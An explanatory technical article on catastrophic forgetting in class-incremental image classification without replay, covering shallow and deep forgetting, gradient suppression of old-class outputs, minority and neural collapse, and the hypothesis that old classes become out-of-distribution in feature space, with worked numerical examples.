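# Catastrophic forgetting in class-incremental learning without replay: how earlier classes become out-of-distribution

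## The learning setting and two ways to measure forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt, often near-total loss of earlier learning when an artificial neural network trains on something new. It is a central obstacle in continual learning, the branch of machine learning in which data arrive in stages and a network has to build on what it can already do. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that companies tend to retrain whole networks from scratch on all their data, at great expense, because updating them on the new data alone ruins performance on the old.

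Forgetting is especially hard to avoid in class-incremental learning, where a classifier learns one set of classes, then another, and must then choose among all of them. If it keeps no examples of the earlier classes, it soon stops recognising them. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) propose that this happens because, once training moves on to new classes, the network represents images of the old classes much as it does images of classes it never learned. Such inputs are usually called out-of-distribution.

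Researchers knew before modern deep learning that new learning would disturb old learning, but in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues expected the many small parameter changes to mostly cancel out. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed otherwise in 1989. They trained a network on 17 sums that involve adding one until it had mastered them, then trained it on 17 sums that involve adding two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, reports that correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material. Van de Ven and colleagues stress that the cause is not too small a network, since the same network can learn both sets when the examples are mixed.

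### A hundred classes in ten stages

CIFAR-100, a standard test bed for this setting, contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes, such as wolf, tulip and tractor. Each class has 500 training images and 100 test images. An experimenter divides the classes at random into ten tasks of ten classes each, and the network trains on one task at a time. The network passes many times over the 5,000 training images of task 1. The experimenter then permanently removes those images and supplies the 5,000 for task 2, and so on up to task 10. After each task, the experimenter tests the network on images from all the classes so far.

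All the network's layers except the last make up the feature map φ, which turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), the image's features. The standard ResNet-18 that Lanzillotta and colleagues train from scratch on CIFAR-100 produces 512 features per image. These features can be pictured as a point in a space, with the images of one class forming a cloud around their average.

The last layer is the head. For each class k it holds a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k, the bias, and from these it computes a score called a logit:

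z_k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so a logit is large when the features point the same way as that class's weight vector. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. It can therefore stop predicting a class because that class's logit has fallen or because another class's logit has risen.

Training needs probabilities, and the softmax function supplies them:

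p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss then charges the network for giving a low probability to the correct class y:

L = −log p_y

The loss is about 0.4 if the correct class is the one with probability 0.67, and about 2.4 if it is the one with probability 0.09. Each training step uses a small batch of images and slightly adjusts every parameter, in both the head and the feature map, to lower the average loss on that batch. During task 5, every batch contains only task 5 images, so accuracy on the earlier classes is not part of the calculation.

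One more ingredient matters later. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the data:

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η g

Here η is the learning rate (the size of the steps), λ is the strength of the decay, and g is the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. In the CIFAR-100 runs of Lanzillotta and colleagues, η is 0.1 and λ is 0.0001, so the decay multiplies a weight by 0.99999 at each step, and this compounds. With batches of 64 images and 200 passes over the data, one task takes about 15,600 steps, and a weight that received no gradient would end at about 86% of its starting size. Where a weight is useful for the current classes, the gradient can offset this shrinkage.

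### What the model knows at test time

How badly a network appears to forget depends on what it receives along with the test image. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, use this criterion to divide incremental learning into three types. Take a network that learns cats and dogs first and cows and horses later. In task-incremental learning, each test image comes with its task number, so the network never has to tell a cat from a cow. Such networks usually have a separate head for each task. In class-incremental learning, the task number is missing, and the network must tell cats from cows even though the two never appeared together in training. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same while the circumstances change, as when a network learns to recognise the same objects indoors and then outdoors. The task number is missing there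 too, but the answer does not depend on it.

They ran CIFAR-100 in all three ways. For the domain-incremental version, they had to make the ten tasks share one set of ten labels, which is rather artificial. The table gives final accuracy over all tasks for plain sequential training and for training on all the data at once.

| Scenario | Task number at test time | Choice | In sequence | All at once |
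|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Supplied | 10 classes of the known task | 61.4% | 78.8% |
| Domain-incremental | Missing, not needed | 10 shared labels | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Class-incremental | Missing, needed | All 100 classes | 7.7% | 49.8% |

Training in sequence lowers the class-incremental network's score by 42 points and the task-incremental network's by 17. The lower layers of both networks were pretrained on a similar dataset and stayed fixed, so these figures understate how much of a network can change when it learns from scratch. Even with pretrained layers, the class-incremental score ends up close to its lower bound.

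### What "without replay" leaves open

Replay means storing some old images in a buffer and mixing them into later training. Without replay, the network never trains on old and new images together. Practical constraints often rule out replay. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, mention laws against storing patients' data long-term, and robots with too little memory to keep everything they have seen.

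A method without replay can still keep other information from earlier tasks. It may keep a copy of the old network and train the new one to give similar outputs on the new images. It may record how much the old tasks relied on each parameter, and penalise changes to the important ones. It may store the average features of each old class, or their covariance, which describes how the features vary around that average. Masana and colleagues call a method exemplar-free if it does not need to store image data from earlier tasks. Read literally, this definition would admit a method that uses a second network to generate imitations of the old images for replay. That seems to miss the point, because the method still relies on replay even though it stores no images. The simplest option is finetuning, which keeps only the current weights and continues training.

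### Shallow and deep forgetting

The standard bookkeeping comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After each task they test the network on every task and enter the results in a square table. Write A_ij for the accuracy on task j after training on task i, so that A_jj is the accuracy on task j when it is fresh. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato average the later changes over the earlier tasks, call the result backward transfer, and identify large negative values with catastrophic forgetting. Lanzillotta and colleagues reverse the sign and take each pair of tasks separately:

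shallow forgetting = A_jj − A_ij

This is the loss at the network's own output. To find out what has happened underneath, they use a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the feature map, sets the head aside, runs labelled training images through the frozen layers, and fits a fresh linear classifier to the features that come out. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) describes the usual routine: one pass through the frozen network, storage of the features, then ordinary cross-entropy training of the new layer and a test on held-out images. If A*_ij is the probe's accuracy on task j after the network has trained on task i, then

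deep forgetting = A*_jj − A*_ij

The probe needs the old training images, which the learner no longer has, so it can measure forgetting but not remedy it. It estimates how much a linear head could still extract from the features if those images were available.

An invented example with three tasks shows the arithmetic. Each cell gives the accuracy of the network's own output, then that of a probe.

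| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80% / 82% | – | – |
| Task 2 | 5% / 60% | 82% / 83% | – |
| Task 3 | 0% / 52% | 4% / 62% | 81% / 82% |

After task 3, shallow forgetting of task 1 is 80 − 0 = 80 points, and deep forgetting is 82 − 52 = 30. For task 2 the figures are 78 and 21. Between the end of task 2 and the end of task 3, probe accuracy on task 1 fell by eight points, while output accuracy fell by five because it had only five left to lose. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that task 1 had been completely forgotten by the end, and that training on task 3 had hardly affected it.

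Earlier work also measured forgetting in two ways. French describes experiments by Hetherington and Seidenberg on networks that seemed to have forgotten everything but often relearned the old material very quickly. He calls this forgetting "shallow" and adds that later work found cases where it was deeper.

### Why the two measures can disagree

Suppose there are only two features. Wolf images have features (0, 2) and fox images have (0, −2). The head's weight vector is (0, 1) for wolf and (0, −1) for fox, with no biases. A wolf image then gets a logit of 2 for wolf and −2 for fox, a fox image gets the reverse, and the network classifies both correctly. Suppose the network then learns tractors, and the tractor logit is 5 for every wolf and fox image. The network now labels them all as tractors, so its accuracy on the two animals is zero. But their features have not changed, and a probe would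 still separate wolves from foxes perfectly.

The features can also move without losing information. If later training moved the wolves to (0, −2) and the foxes to (0, 2), the old weight vectors would misclassify every animal, even though the distance between the two clouds stayed the same. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports something similar in trained networks, where much of the detailed information about old tasks had become misaligned but was not fully deleted. If both clouds instead moved to (0, 0) and merged, no probe or head could separate them. Output errors are therefore guaranteed when the features no longer separate two classes, but they can also occur when the features still do.

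Neither number is an exact measure of forgetting. Masana and colleagues warn that in class-incremental learning, accuracy on an old task falls partly because the network must choose among more classes. It has to distinguish a wolf from nine other classes after task 1 and from 99 after task 10. Van de Ven and colleagues trained networks on all the data at once, so there was no sequence of tasks to cause forgetting. These networks scored 78.8% when choosing among ten classes and 49.8% when choosing among a hundred. A table like the one above could therefore show a drop of 29 points without any forgetting. Fitting the probe over the same set of classes both times removes this distortion from the deep measure.

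Probe accuracy can also mislead, because features can separate classes they were never trained to separate. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of deliberate forgetting, a probe reached 45% on material left out of the network's training, while the network's own output scored zero. A respectable probe score on an old class is therefore weak evidence that the network has kept what it learned about that class. The score should be compared with the probe score of a network that never saw the class.

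Even with these allowances, finetuning fails almost completely at the output. In the ten-task CIFAR-100 sequence, Masana and colleagues found that plain finetuning started at 80.7% after task 1 and finished with an average of 7.9% over the ten tasks. A network that scored 79% on its latest task and 0% on the other nine would get the same average. The old test images have not changed, and mixed training would have taught the same network all hundred classes. The old classes could fail because the output head no longer predicts them or because their features no longer distinguish them.

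## How training on new classes suppresses the old classes' outputs

During a new task, every training image belongs to a new class, so an old class is never the correct label. Cross-entropy therefore pushes down the old classes' logits, starting with the first batch.

### One gradient step

For an image of class y, the loss −log p_y equals

L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The slope of the second term with respect to the logit z_k is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is the probability p_k. The first term adds −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. Write t_k for the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Then

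∂L/∂z_k = p_k − t_k

Since z_k = w_k · h + b_k, where h = φ(x) is the image's feature vector, the slopes for the head follow at once:

∂L/∂w_k = (p_k − t_k) h  and  ∂L/∂b_k = p_k − t_k

*DLER* (2026), which proposes a replay method, gives the same formulas and adds the condition that the features must not be negative. ResNet-18 meets this condition because its last features come from units that replace negative values with zero. For a new-class image, each old class has a target of 0 and a probability above 0, so gradient descent lowers the old class's bias and lowers or leaves unchanged every entry of its weight vector. No image in the new task raises these values. A new class's own images raise its bias and weights, while images of the other new classes lower them.

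Take a network that has learned wolves and foxes and now sees its first tractor, with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Class | Logit | Probability | Target | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf (old) | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Fox (old) | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Tractor (new, correct) | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | −0.91 |

The gradients sum to zero. The step lowers the wolf logit most, because wolf was the most probable wrong answer.

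The same step changes the logits of images that are not in the batch. For an old image with features h′, the logit of class k changes by

−η (p_k − t_k)(h · h′ + 1)

The dot product measures how much the two images' features overlap, and the 1 comes from the bias. If the features are non-negative, the dot product cannot be negative, so training on a tractor image cannot raise the wolf logit of a wolf image.

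Suppose the tractor image has features (1, 1, 1) and the wolf image has features (2, 0, 0), so their overlap (dot product) is 2. The weight vectors are (2, 0, 0) for wolf, (0, 1, 0) for fox and (0, 0, 0) for tractor, and all biases are zero. These values give the logits in the table above. We then train only the head on this single tractor image, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay. The wolf image's logits change as follows.

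| Logit on the wolf image | Before | After 1 step | After 33 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 4.00 | 3.80 | 2.45 |
| Fox | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.93 |
| Tractor | 0.00 | 0.27 | 2.48 |

After 33 steps, the network classifies the wolf as a tractor. The rise in the tractor logit contributed more to this error than the fall in the wolf logit. The wolf logit is still more than three points above the fox logit, and the wolf's features have not changed, so the forgetting is purely shallow.

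### The push on the features

In a real network, the feature map trains too. The gradient of the loss with respect to the tractor image's features is Σ_k (p_k − t_k) w_k, or about (1.33, 0.24, 0) in the example. The training step therefore mostly reduces the first feature, which the head uses to recognise wolves. Wolf images pass through the same layers, so the step can reduce that feature for them too.

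Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, work out what this does in a simplified model. They treat an image's feature vector as a sum of patterns, such as asphalt or grass. Pattern i has a direction d_i in feature space and is present in image x with a strength f_i(x), which is never negative:

φ(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

The strengths are given, and training changes the directions. With a single head for all classes and cross-entropy loss, the average change in a direction during the new task is

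Δd_i = −η [ Σ_new E[(p_c − t_c) f_i] w_c + Σ_old E[p_c f_i] w_c ]

E is the average over the new task's images, and each sum runs over the classes c named beneath it. The first sum fits the new classes. The second is the suppressive term, which moves the pattern's direction away from the weight vectors of the old classes. Suppose asphalt helped the network to recognise trucks, and the next task contains cars on asphalt. Whenever the network gives a car image some probability of being a truck, training turns the asphalt direction away from the truck weight vector. Truck images contain the same asphalt, so their truck logit falls too. Patterns that appear in none of the new images receive no gradient.

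Under cross-entropy, the term that suppresses an old class c is weighted by the class's probability p_c, so it fades as the network learns to classify new images confidently and assigns almost no probability to the old classes. Under squared error, where the loss is half the squared difference between each raw score and its target, the weight is the score z_c instead. The table compares the two losses at the start of the new task and after the new class's score has risen far above the old classes' scores.

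| Logits (old, old, new) | Cross-entropy gradients | Squared-error gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, −0.91 | 2, 1, −1 |
| 2, 1, 8 | 0.002, 0.001, −0.003 | 2, 1, 7 |

With squared error, the gradient on an old class's score depends only on that score, not on how far the new class's score exceeds it. Training lowers positive old scores and raises negative ones until they reach zero. Masip and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy may damage the features less, provided the network can separate the new classes well from the old.

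The old classes lose accuracy even when the features are damaged less. In the worked example, the model gives the tractor image a tractor probability of 0.94 by the time its predicted label for the wolf image changes. Training has nearly stopped pushing down the old classes' outputs by then, but nothing in the new task reverses the suppression that has already happened.

How much the suppressive term matters in a full network is still unclear. Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes, and followed the five most important patterns of each task. They compared a shared head with separate heads, which have no suppressive term. The alignment between the patterns and the weight vectors that read them fell more gradually with the shared head, although the suppressive term would suggest a faster fall. Patterns did seem to overlap more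 as tasks accumulated. They leave the explanation open, and they did not compare the two losses.

### Minority collapse

Without replay, the old classes have no examples while the model trains on the new ones, which makes them the extreme case of a rare class. Research on unbalanced data therefore shows where their weight vectors would end up if this training continued indefinitely.

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, replace everything below the head with free variables. Each training image gets a feature vector h_ki that the optimiser may place anywhere, as if the lower layers could produce any features required. The problem is then to minimise the average cross-entropy loss over the head's weights and these features, subject to two limits:

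(1/K) Σ_k ‖w_k‖² ≤ E_W  and  (1/K) Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i ‖h_ki‖² ≤ E_H

K is the number of classes and n_k is the number of images in class k. The limits stand in for weight decay, without which the weights could grow without bound. When all classes have the same number of images, the best solution is the symmetric arrangement known as neural collapse.

They then give some classes many images and others few, and call the ratio between the two R. As R grows, the angles between the rare classes' weight vectors shrink. In minority collapse, which occurs at a finite threshold of R, the vectors become identical and the network gives all the rare classes equal probability on any image. The threshold is lower when the limits are tighter or when fewer of the classes are rare. Fang and colleagues find this threshold numerically, and prove only that the differences between the vectors vanish as R goes to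 infinity.

They also found the effect in real networks. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven common classes and three rare ones. The rare classes' weight vectors became parallel when each common class had 5,000 images and each rare class had one. They trained another ResNet-18 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, with 6,000 images for each of seven common classes and six for each of three rare ones. Its accuracy was 66.1% overall but 5.5% on the rare classes, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

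Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, derive an exact threshold for non-negative features. With N images in total and decay strengths λ_W on the head and λ_H on the features, class k collapses if

n_k ≤ N² · K/(K − 1) · λ_W λ_H

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, find a threshold of similar form without restricting features to be non-negative. Any weight decay makes the threshold positive, so a class with no images is always below it. A single image can be enough to avoid exact collapse. With 5,000 images, 20 classes and the weight decay strengths that Dang and colleagues use for CIFAR-100 (0.0001 and 0.00001), the threshold is about 0.03 images. Avoiding exact collapse does not guarantee good accuracy.

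For zero images there is also a short proof that does not need free features. Take the new images' features as they are, and suppose that weight decay of strength λ applies to the head. The head's training problem then has exactly one minimum. Old classes enter the loss only through the sum inside the softmax, so swapping the weight vectors of two old classes changes nothing. At a unique minimum, those vectors must therefore be equal. Setting the gradient to zero shows where they lie:

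w_old = −(1/λN) Σ_i p_old(x_i) h_i

The weight vector the old classes share points in the opposite direction from a weighted sum of the new images' features. If features are non-negative, this vector has no positive entries, so the old classes' logits cannot be positive on any image. The weight vectors of all the classes sum to zero at this minimum, so at least one new class has a logit of zero or more. Ignoring biases, some new class therefore scores at least as high as every old class on any image, including images of wolves.

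Lanzillotta and colleagues treat minority collapse as the end state of class-incremental training without replay, but one task may be too short to reach it. If no new image uses a feature, only weight decay can shrink the difference between the wolf and fox weights for that feature. At the settings described earlier, about 86% of that difference remains after one later task and about a quarter after nine. Fang and colleagues also trained networks with no images at all of the rare classes, and the weight vectors for those classes ended up almost exactly equal in length. But those networks had never learned the rare classes, so there were no learned differences to remove. In a class-incremental network, the tractor output can exceed the wolf and fox outputs long before the wolf and fox weight vectors coincide.

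### Bias towards recent classes

The result is a strong bias toward the classes of the latest task, which is clearest in plain finetuning. For the ten-task CIFAR-100 experiment described earlier, Masana and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 from scratch, averaged the results of ten runs, and set aside a tenth of the training images for validation. They also tested a variant that freezes the old classes' output weights and computes the loss over only the current classes. Multiplying each average accuracy by the number of tasks gives the sum of the separate task accuracies.

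| After task | Plain finetuning: average | Sum over tasks | Old outputs frozen: average | Sum over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.9% | 84 | 31.0% | 93 |
| 9 | 9.0% | 81 | 11.6% | 104 |
| 10 | 7.9% | 79 | 10.1% | 101 |

With plain finetuning, the sum stays near the 80.7% that the network scored after task 1, as expected if training on each new task erased what the network had learned from the previous one. The confusion matrix also shows that the network assigns most images from old tasks to the latest classes, which is consistent with this explanation.

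Freezing the old output weights saves only about 20 points, spread over all the earlier tasks. It stops the old weight vectors from shrinking or changing direction, but the new classes' logits can still rise on old images, and the features can still change. The modified loss also never compares new classes with old ones. Adding 10 to every new logit would leave the loss unchanged, so training doesn't control how high the new logits are relative to the old ones.

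*Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) describes two ways to prevent new images from pushing down the old classes' logits. The "labels trick" computes the softmax only over classes in the current batch, while the separated softmax uses one softmax for old classes and another for new ones. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) reports that freezing the weights of absent classes removes much of the bias. This result is more encouraging than the table suggests, but in that setting classes come back in later tasks, so their weights can readjust.

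The bias toward newer classes also appears in the head's parameters. Masana and colleagues found larger weight vectors and higher bias terms for later tasks, even in a network trained with replay (iCaRL with 2,000 stored images).

The earlier a class is learned, the more later images train the model against predicting it. In a ten-task CIFAR-100 sequence, a class from task 1 is a wrong answer for 45,000 later images, and a class from task 9 for only 5,000. Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, argue that the usual corrections do not account for these differences among old classes because they treat the problem as an imbalance between old and new.

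### What repairing the head can recover

The simplest repair adds the same constant to every logit of the latest task. In the worked example, subtracting 1 from the tractor logit after 33 steps makes the network recognise the wolf again, and the tractor image is still labelled correctly by a comfortable margin.

In *What Must Replay Preserve?*, Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. They used a replay method called DER++ with 500 stored images, so their figures do not apply directly to training without replay. DER++ stores each image with the logits the network gave it at the time, and trains the network to keep matching them. When they dropped the matching for classes learned after an image was stored, little remained to keep those classes' logits low on old images. Final accuracy fell from 37.6% to 22.5%. Older tasks lost 17.8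 points on average, while the latest task gained 8.9.

In a separate set of eight runs, the same change caused a drop of 14.9 points. The constant, which they fitted on 500 training images withheld from the start, reduced the drop to 1.8 points, so most of it came from a uniform offset in one group of logits. They also kept the matching but shuffled the stored logits among the incorrect classes within each earlier task. This caused a drop of 4.3 points before the correction and 4.0 after it. A constant for the latest task can't fix these errors because it doesn't change which old class has the highest logit among the old classes.

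More elaborate corrections also bring limited gains. With five tasks of 20 classes and 2,000 stored images, Masana and colleagues got 40.9% accuracy from finetuning with replay and between 43.5% and 47.6% from five methods that address the bias. The two most accurate methods still favoured recent classes, so methods that removed more of the bias were not always more accurate. On a sequence of six very different datasets, from flowers to aircraft, bias correction had no clear advantage. Masana and colleagues suspect that confusion between classes from different tasks was the larger problem there, since the network had never learned features to tell them apart.

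Giving the network the task number removes all competition between tasks. This raises finetuning's accuracy in the ten-task experiment from 10.1% to 38.3%, which is still less than half of the 80.7% that the network scored on its first ten classes. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the features have moved and the old weight vectors no longer fit them. Refitting the whole head, as a linear probe does, would fix that part, but it could not separate classes whose features have merged. Ma and Zhu similarly object that correcting only the head leaves the drift in the layers below it unchanged.

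Without replay, even the simple constant is hard to set. Deng and colleagues chose it so that the average probability assigned to the latest task matched that task's known share of the withheld images. A learner that has only new images cannot make this comparison, because all of them belong to the latest task.

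## Why old-class data becomes out-of-distribution in feature space

How an old class's features change depends on the classes the network is learning now. Late in training, the features of the new classes settle into a very regular arrangement, which determines which directions in feature space affect the predictions. The features of old-class images have, on average, almost no component in those directions.

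### Neural collapse

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the loss can keep falling after a network labels every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how the features change in this phase. They trained three types of image network on seven datasets, including CIFAR-100, mostly for 350 passes over the data. The features of the training images and the weights of the head moved towards the same symmetrical pattern, which they named neural collapse.

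Write μ_k for the average feature vector of class k, and μ_G for the average of these vectors over the K classes in training. The centred mean μ̃_k = μ_k − μ_G is then the position of class k relative to the middle of all the classes. Neural collapse has four properties, of which three matter here. The spread within each class vanishes, so all the training images of tractors end up with nearly the same features (NC1):

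E ‖φ(x) − μ_k‖² → 0  for images x of class k

The centred means become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle (NC2):

‖μ̃_k‖ − ‖μ̃_j‖ → 0  and  cos(μ̃_k, μ̃_j) → −1/(K − 1)  for k ≠ j

The head's weight vectors line up with the centred means, with one positive scaling factor α for all classes (NC3):

w_k → α μ̃_k

The cosine follows from the centring, which makes the class means sum to zero. If all K means have length r and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K r² (1 + (K − 1) c), which is zero only when c = −1/(K − 1). No set of K vectors can have a wider angle between every pair. The means form a simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees.

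Suppose a network is learning tractors, tulips and bridges, and has three features, each of which responds to one of these classes.

| Class | Average features | Centred mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor | (3, 0, 0) | (2, −1, −1) |
| Tulip | (0, 3, 0) | (−1, 2, −1) |
| Bridge | (0, 0, 3) | (−1, −1, 2) |

The global mean is (1, 1, 1). Each centred mean has a squared length of 6, and each pair has a dot product of −3, so the cosine is −1/2, which matches the formula. The entries of each centred mean add up to zero, so all three lie in one plane. The class means form an equilateral triangle with the global mean at its centre. The centred means point from the centre to the corners, 120 degrees apart, and the head's weight vectors point in the same three directions.

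Real networks only approach this picture. Complete collapse requires training long past zero training error, although *MahaVar* (2026), a study of how to detect unfamiliar inputs, notes that the pattern appears earlier across many architectures. Lanzillotta and colleagues saw it emerge in every task of a CIFAR-100 sequence in which they replayed 5% of the old images. The pattern also describes the training images and may not extend to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the test images did not collapse in the same way in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore distinguish the mean of a class's images in training from the mean of its whole population. Forgetting concerns the population means, because the old classes have no images in training.

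### The active subspace

The active subspace, S, is the set of all linear combinations of the centred means of the classes currently in training. In the example, S is the plane of the triangle. Because the centred means sum to zero, K classes span at most K − 1 dimensions. In the CIFAR-100 runs without replay, each task has ten classes, so S has nine dimensions, while ResNet-18's feature space has 512.

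Any feature vector h splits into a part h_S inside S and a part h_⊥ at right angles to it. Under NC3 the weight vectors of the new classes lie in S, so

w_k · h = w_k · h_S

The part outside S has no effect on the new classes' scores, but it can still hold a good deal of information. For instance, the example could have a fourth feature with a value of 2 for wolves and 0 for foxes, tractors, tulips and bridges. Each new weight vector has an entry of zero for this feature, so it wouldn't change the new scores, but a linear probe could use it to separate wolves from foxes.

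The gradient on the features behaves the same way. As the previous section showed, it is a sum of weight vectors, each multiplied by its class's error. Once the old classes' probabilities are close to zero, only the new classes' weight vectors contribute, so the gradient lies in S. Training then moves the features of new images along the directions that separate the new classes from one another.

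Each task has its own subspace S, defined by the centred means of its classes. When the network moves from wolves and foxes to tractors, tulips and bridges, S changes to the subspace of the new classes, and the loss does not depend on where wolf images fall within it.

### The hypothesis and its definition of out-of-distribution

Lanzillotta and colleagues propose that old classes become like classes the network never learned. If so, a network training on its fifth task represents a class from task 1 in much the same way as a class from task 9, which it has not yet seen.

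To make this testable, they define a class c as out-of-distribution if its average feature vector has no component in the active subspace:

P_S E[φ(x)] = 0  for images x of class c

The projection P_S onto S keeps h_S and discards h_⊥. If wolf images have average features of (1, 1, 1), the class meets this definition, because (1, 1, 1) has a dot product of zero with each of the three centred means. The average wolf image is then equally similar to a tractor, a tulip and a bridge.

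We can plausibly expect something close to this because the directions in S separate tractors from tulips and bridges, so a wolf image has a component along them only to the extent that it resembles one of these classes more than the others. Some wolf images will have tractor-like edges and others a tulip-like background. Over many images, these accidental resemblances may largely cancel. The argument is weaker for an old class that really does resemble a new one.

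Lanzillotta and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that minority collapse, which the previous section described for rare classes, guarantees that old-class features converge to the origin, where any projection is zero. This seems too strong. In the simplified model behind minority collapse, every feature vector belongs to a training image, so a class with no images has no feature vectors to optimise. The model shows what happens to the old classes' weight vectors but not where the feature map sends an old image, so that part of the hypothesis depends on measurements.

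The definition comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. At regular intervals during training, they tested the networks on images from CIFAR-100 and from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. For each of these unfamiliar datasets, they computed the cosine between the average of its images' features and the mean of each trained class. The magnitudes of these cosines fell towards zero during training. They proposed this orthogonality between familiar and unfamiliar data as a fifth property of neural collapse.

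Lanzillotta and colleagues' definition differs slightly from this property, although they describe it as a restatement. Ben Ammar and colleagues pool all the unfamiliar images into one average, so deviations in different classes can cancel. They also use uncentred class means. A vector orthogonal to every uncentred mean is also orthogonal to every centred mean, because the centred means are combinations of the uncentred ones. The reverse does not hold. For example, the wolf average (1, 1, 1) is orthogonal to S, but its cosine with the tractor mean (3, 0, 0) is 0.58. Applied to one class at a time, Lanzillotta and colleagues' definition is therefore easier to satisfy.

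Guo, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, use the similar phrase "out-of-distribution forgetting" for something else, the effects of a small change to the training images of a single class. They taught networks the ten handwritten digits of MNIST one at a time, and altered a four-pixel square in the corner of 90% of the training images of the digit 3. The test images were unaltered. With a method that constrains weight changes to protect earlier learning, accuracy on the digit 3 was as follows.

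| Training images of the digit 3 | Right after learning it | After all ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.5% | 89.3% |
| 90% altered | 92.9% | 51.9% |

In this experiment, the images differ between training and testing. Guo and colleagues say that they are not studying the shift from one task to the next. In the hypothesis about forgetting, the wolf images stay the same, while the feature map and the classes that define S change.

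### Orthogonal features and uniform outputs

Studies often find that classifiers make less confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that, under neural collapse, a class is out-of-distribution by their geometric definition exactly when the network's average output for that class favours none of the classes in training.

The argument is short. Let m be the average feature vector of an old class, and suppose that the head has no biases. Logits are linear in the features, so the old class's average logit for new class k is

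z̄_k = w_k · m = α μ̃_k · m

If m is orthogonal to S, all K of these logits are zero, and softmax turns them into a probability of 1/K each. For the other direction, suppose the K average logits all have the same value a. Adding them up gives

K a = α (Σ_k μ̃_k) · m = 0

because the centred means sum to zero. So a is zero, m is orthogonal to every centred mean, and the class is out-of-distribution. The proof uses only the alignment between weights and centred means (NC3). The equal lengths and angles play no part in it.

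If the head has biases and m is orthogonal, each average logit equals its bias, so the output is uniform only if the biases are equal. The result also applies only to the classes in training. The head still has outputs for wolf and fox, but at the minimum described in the previous section, some new class always scores at least as high as they do. An average output that is uniform over the new classes is therefore not evidence that the network still recognises a wolf.

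The result also does not imply that the network is uncertain about each wolf image. In the example, α could be 1 and three wolf images could have features that average to (1, 1, 1).

| Input | Features | Logits (tractor, tulip, bridge) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor image | (3, 0, 0) | 6, −3, −3 | 0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001 |
| Wolf image A | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 3, −1.5, −1.5 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
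| Wolf image B | (0.5, 2, 0.5) | −1.5, 3, −1.5 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 |
| Wolf image C | (0.5, 0.5, 2) | −1.5, −1.5, 3 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 |
| Average wolf features | (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The wolf class fits the definition perfectly, yet the network labels its images as a tractor, a tulip and a bridge, each with 98% confidence. Ben Ammar and colleagues likewise note that their own result, a zero projection for the average of the unfamiliar data, does not imply a zero projection for each input.

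Their detector scores an image by the share of its feature vector's length that lies in the main directions of the training features. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a random CIFAR-10 image outscored a random SVHN image 96% of the time. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs, this fell to 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Using the network's highest softmax probability as the score gave 75%. Old and new classes from the same dataset are probably at least as hard to tell apart in this way, so many individual old images may well have a sizeable component in S even where the class average has almost none.

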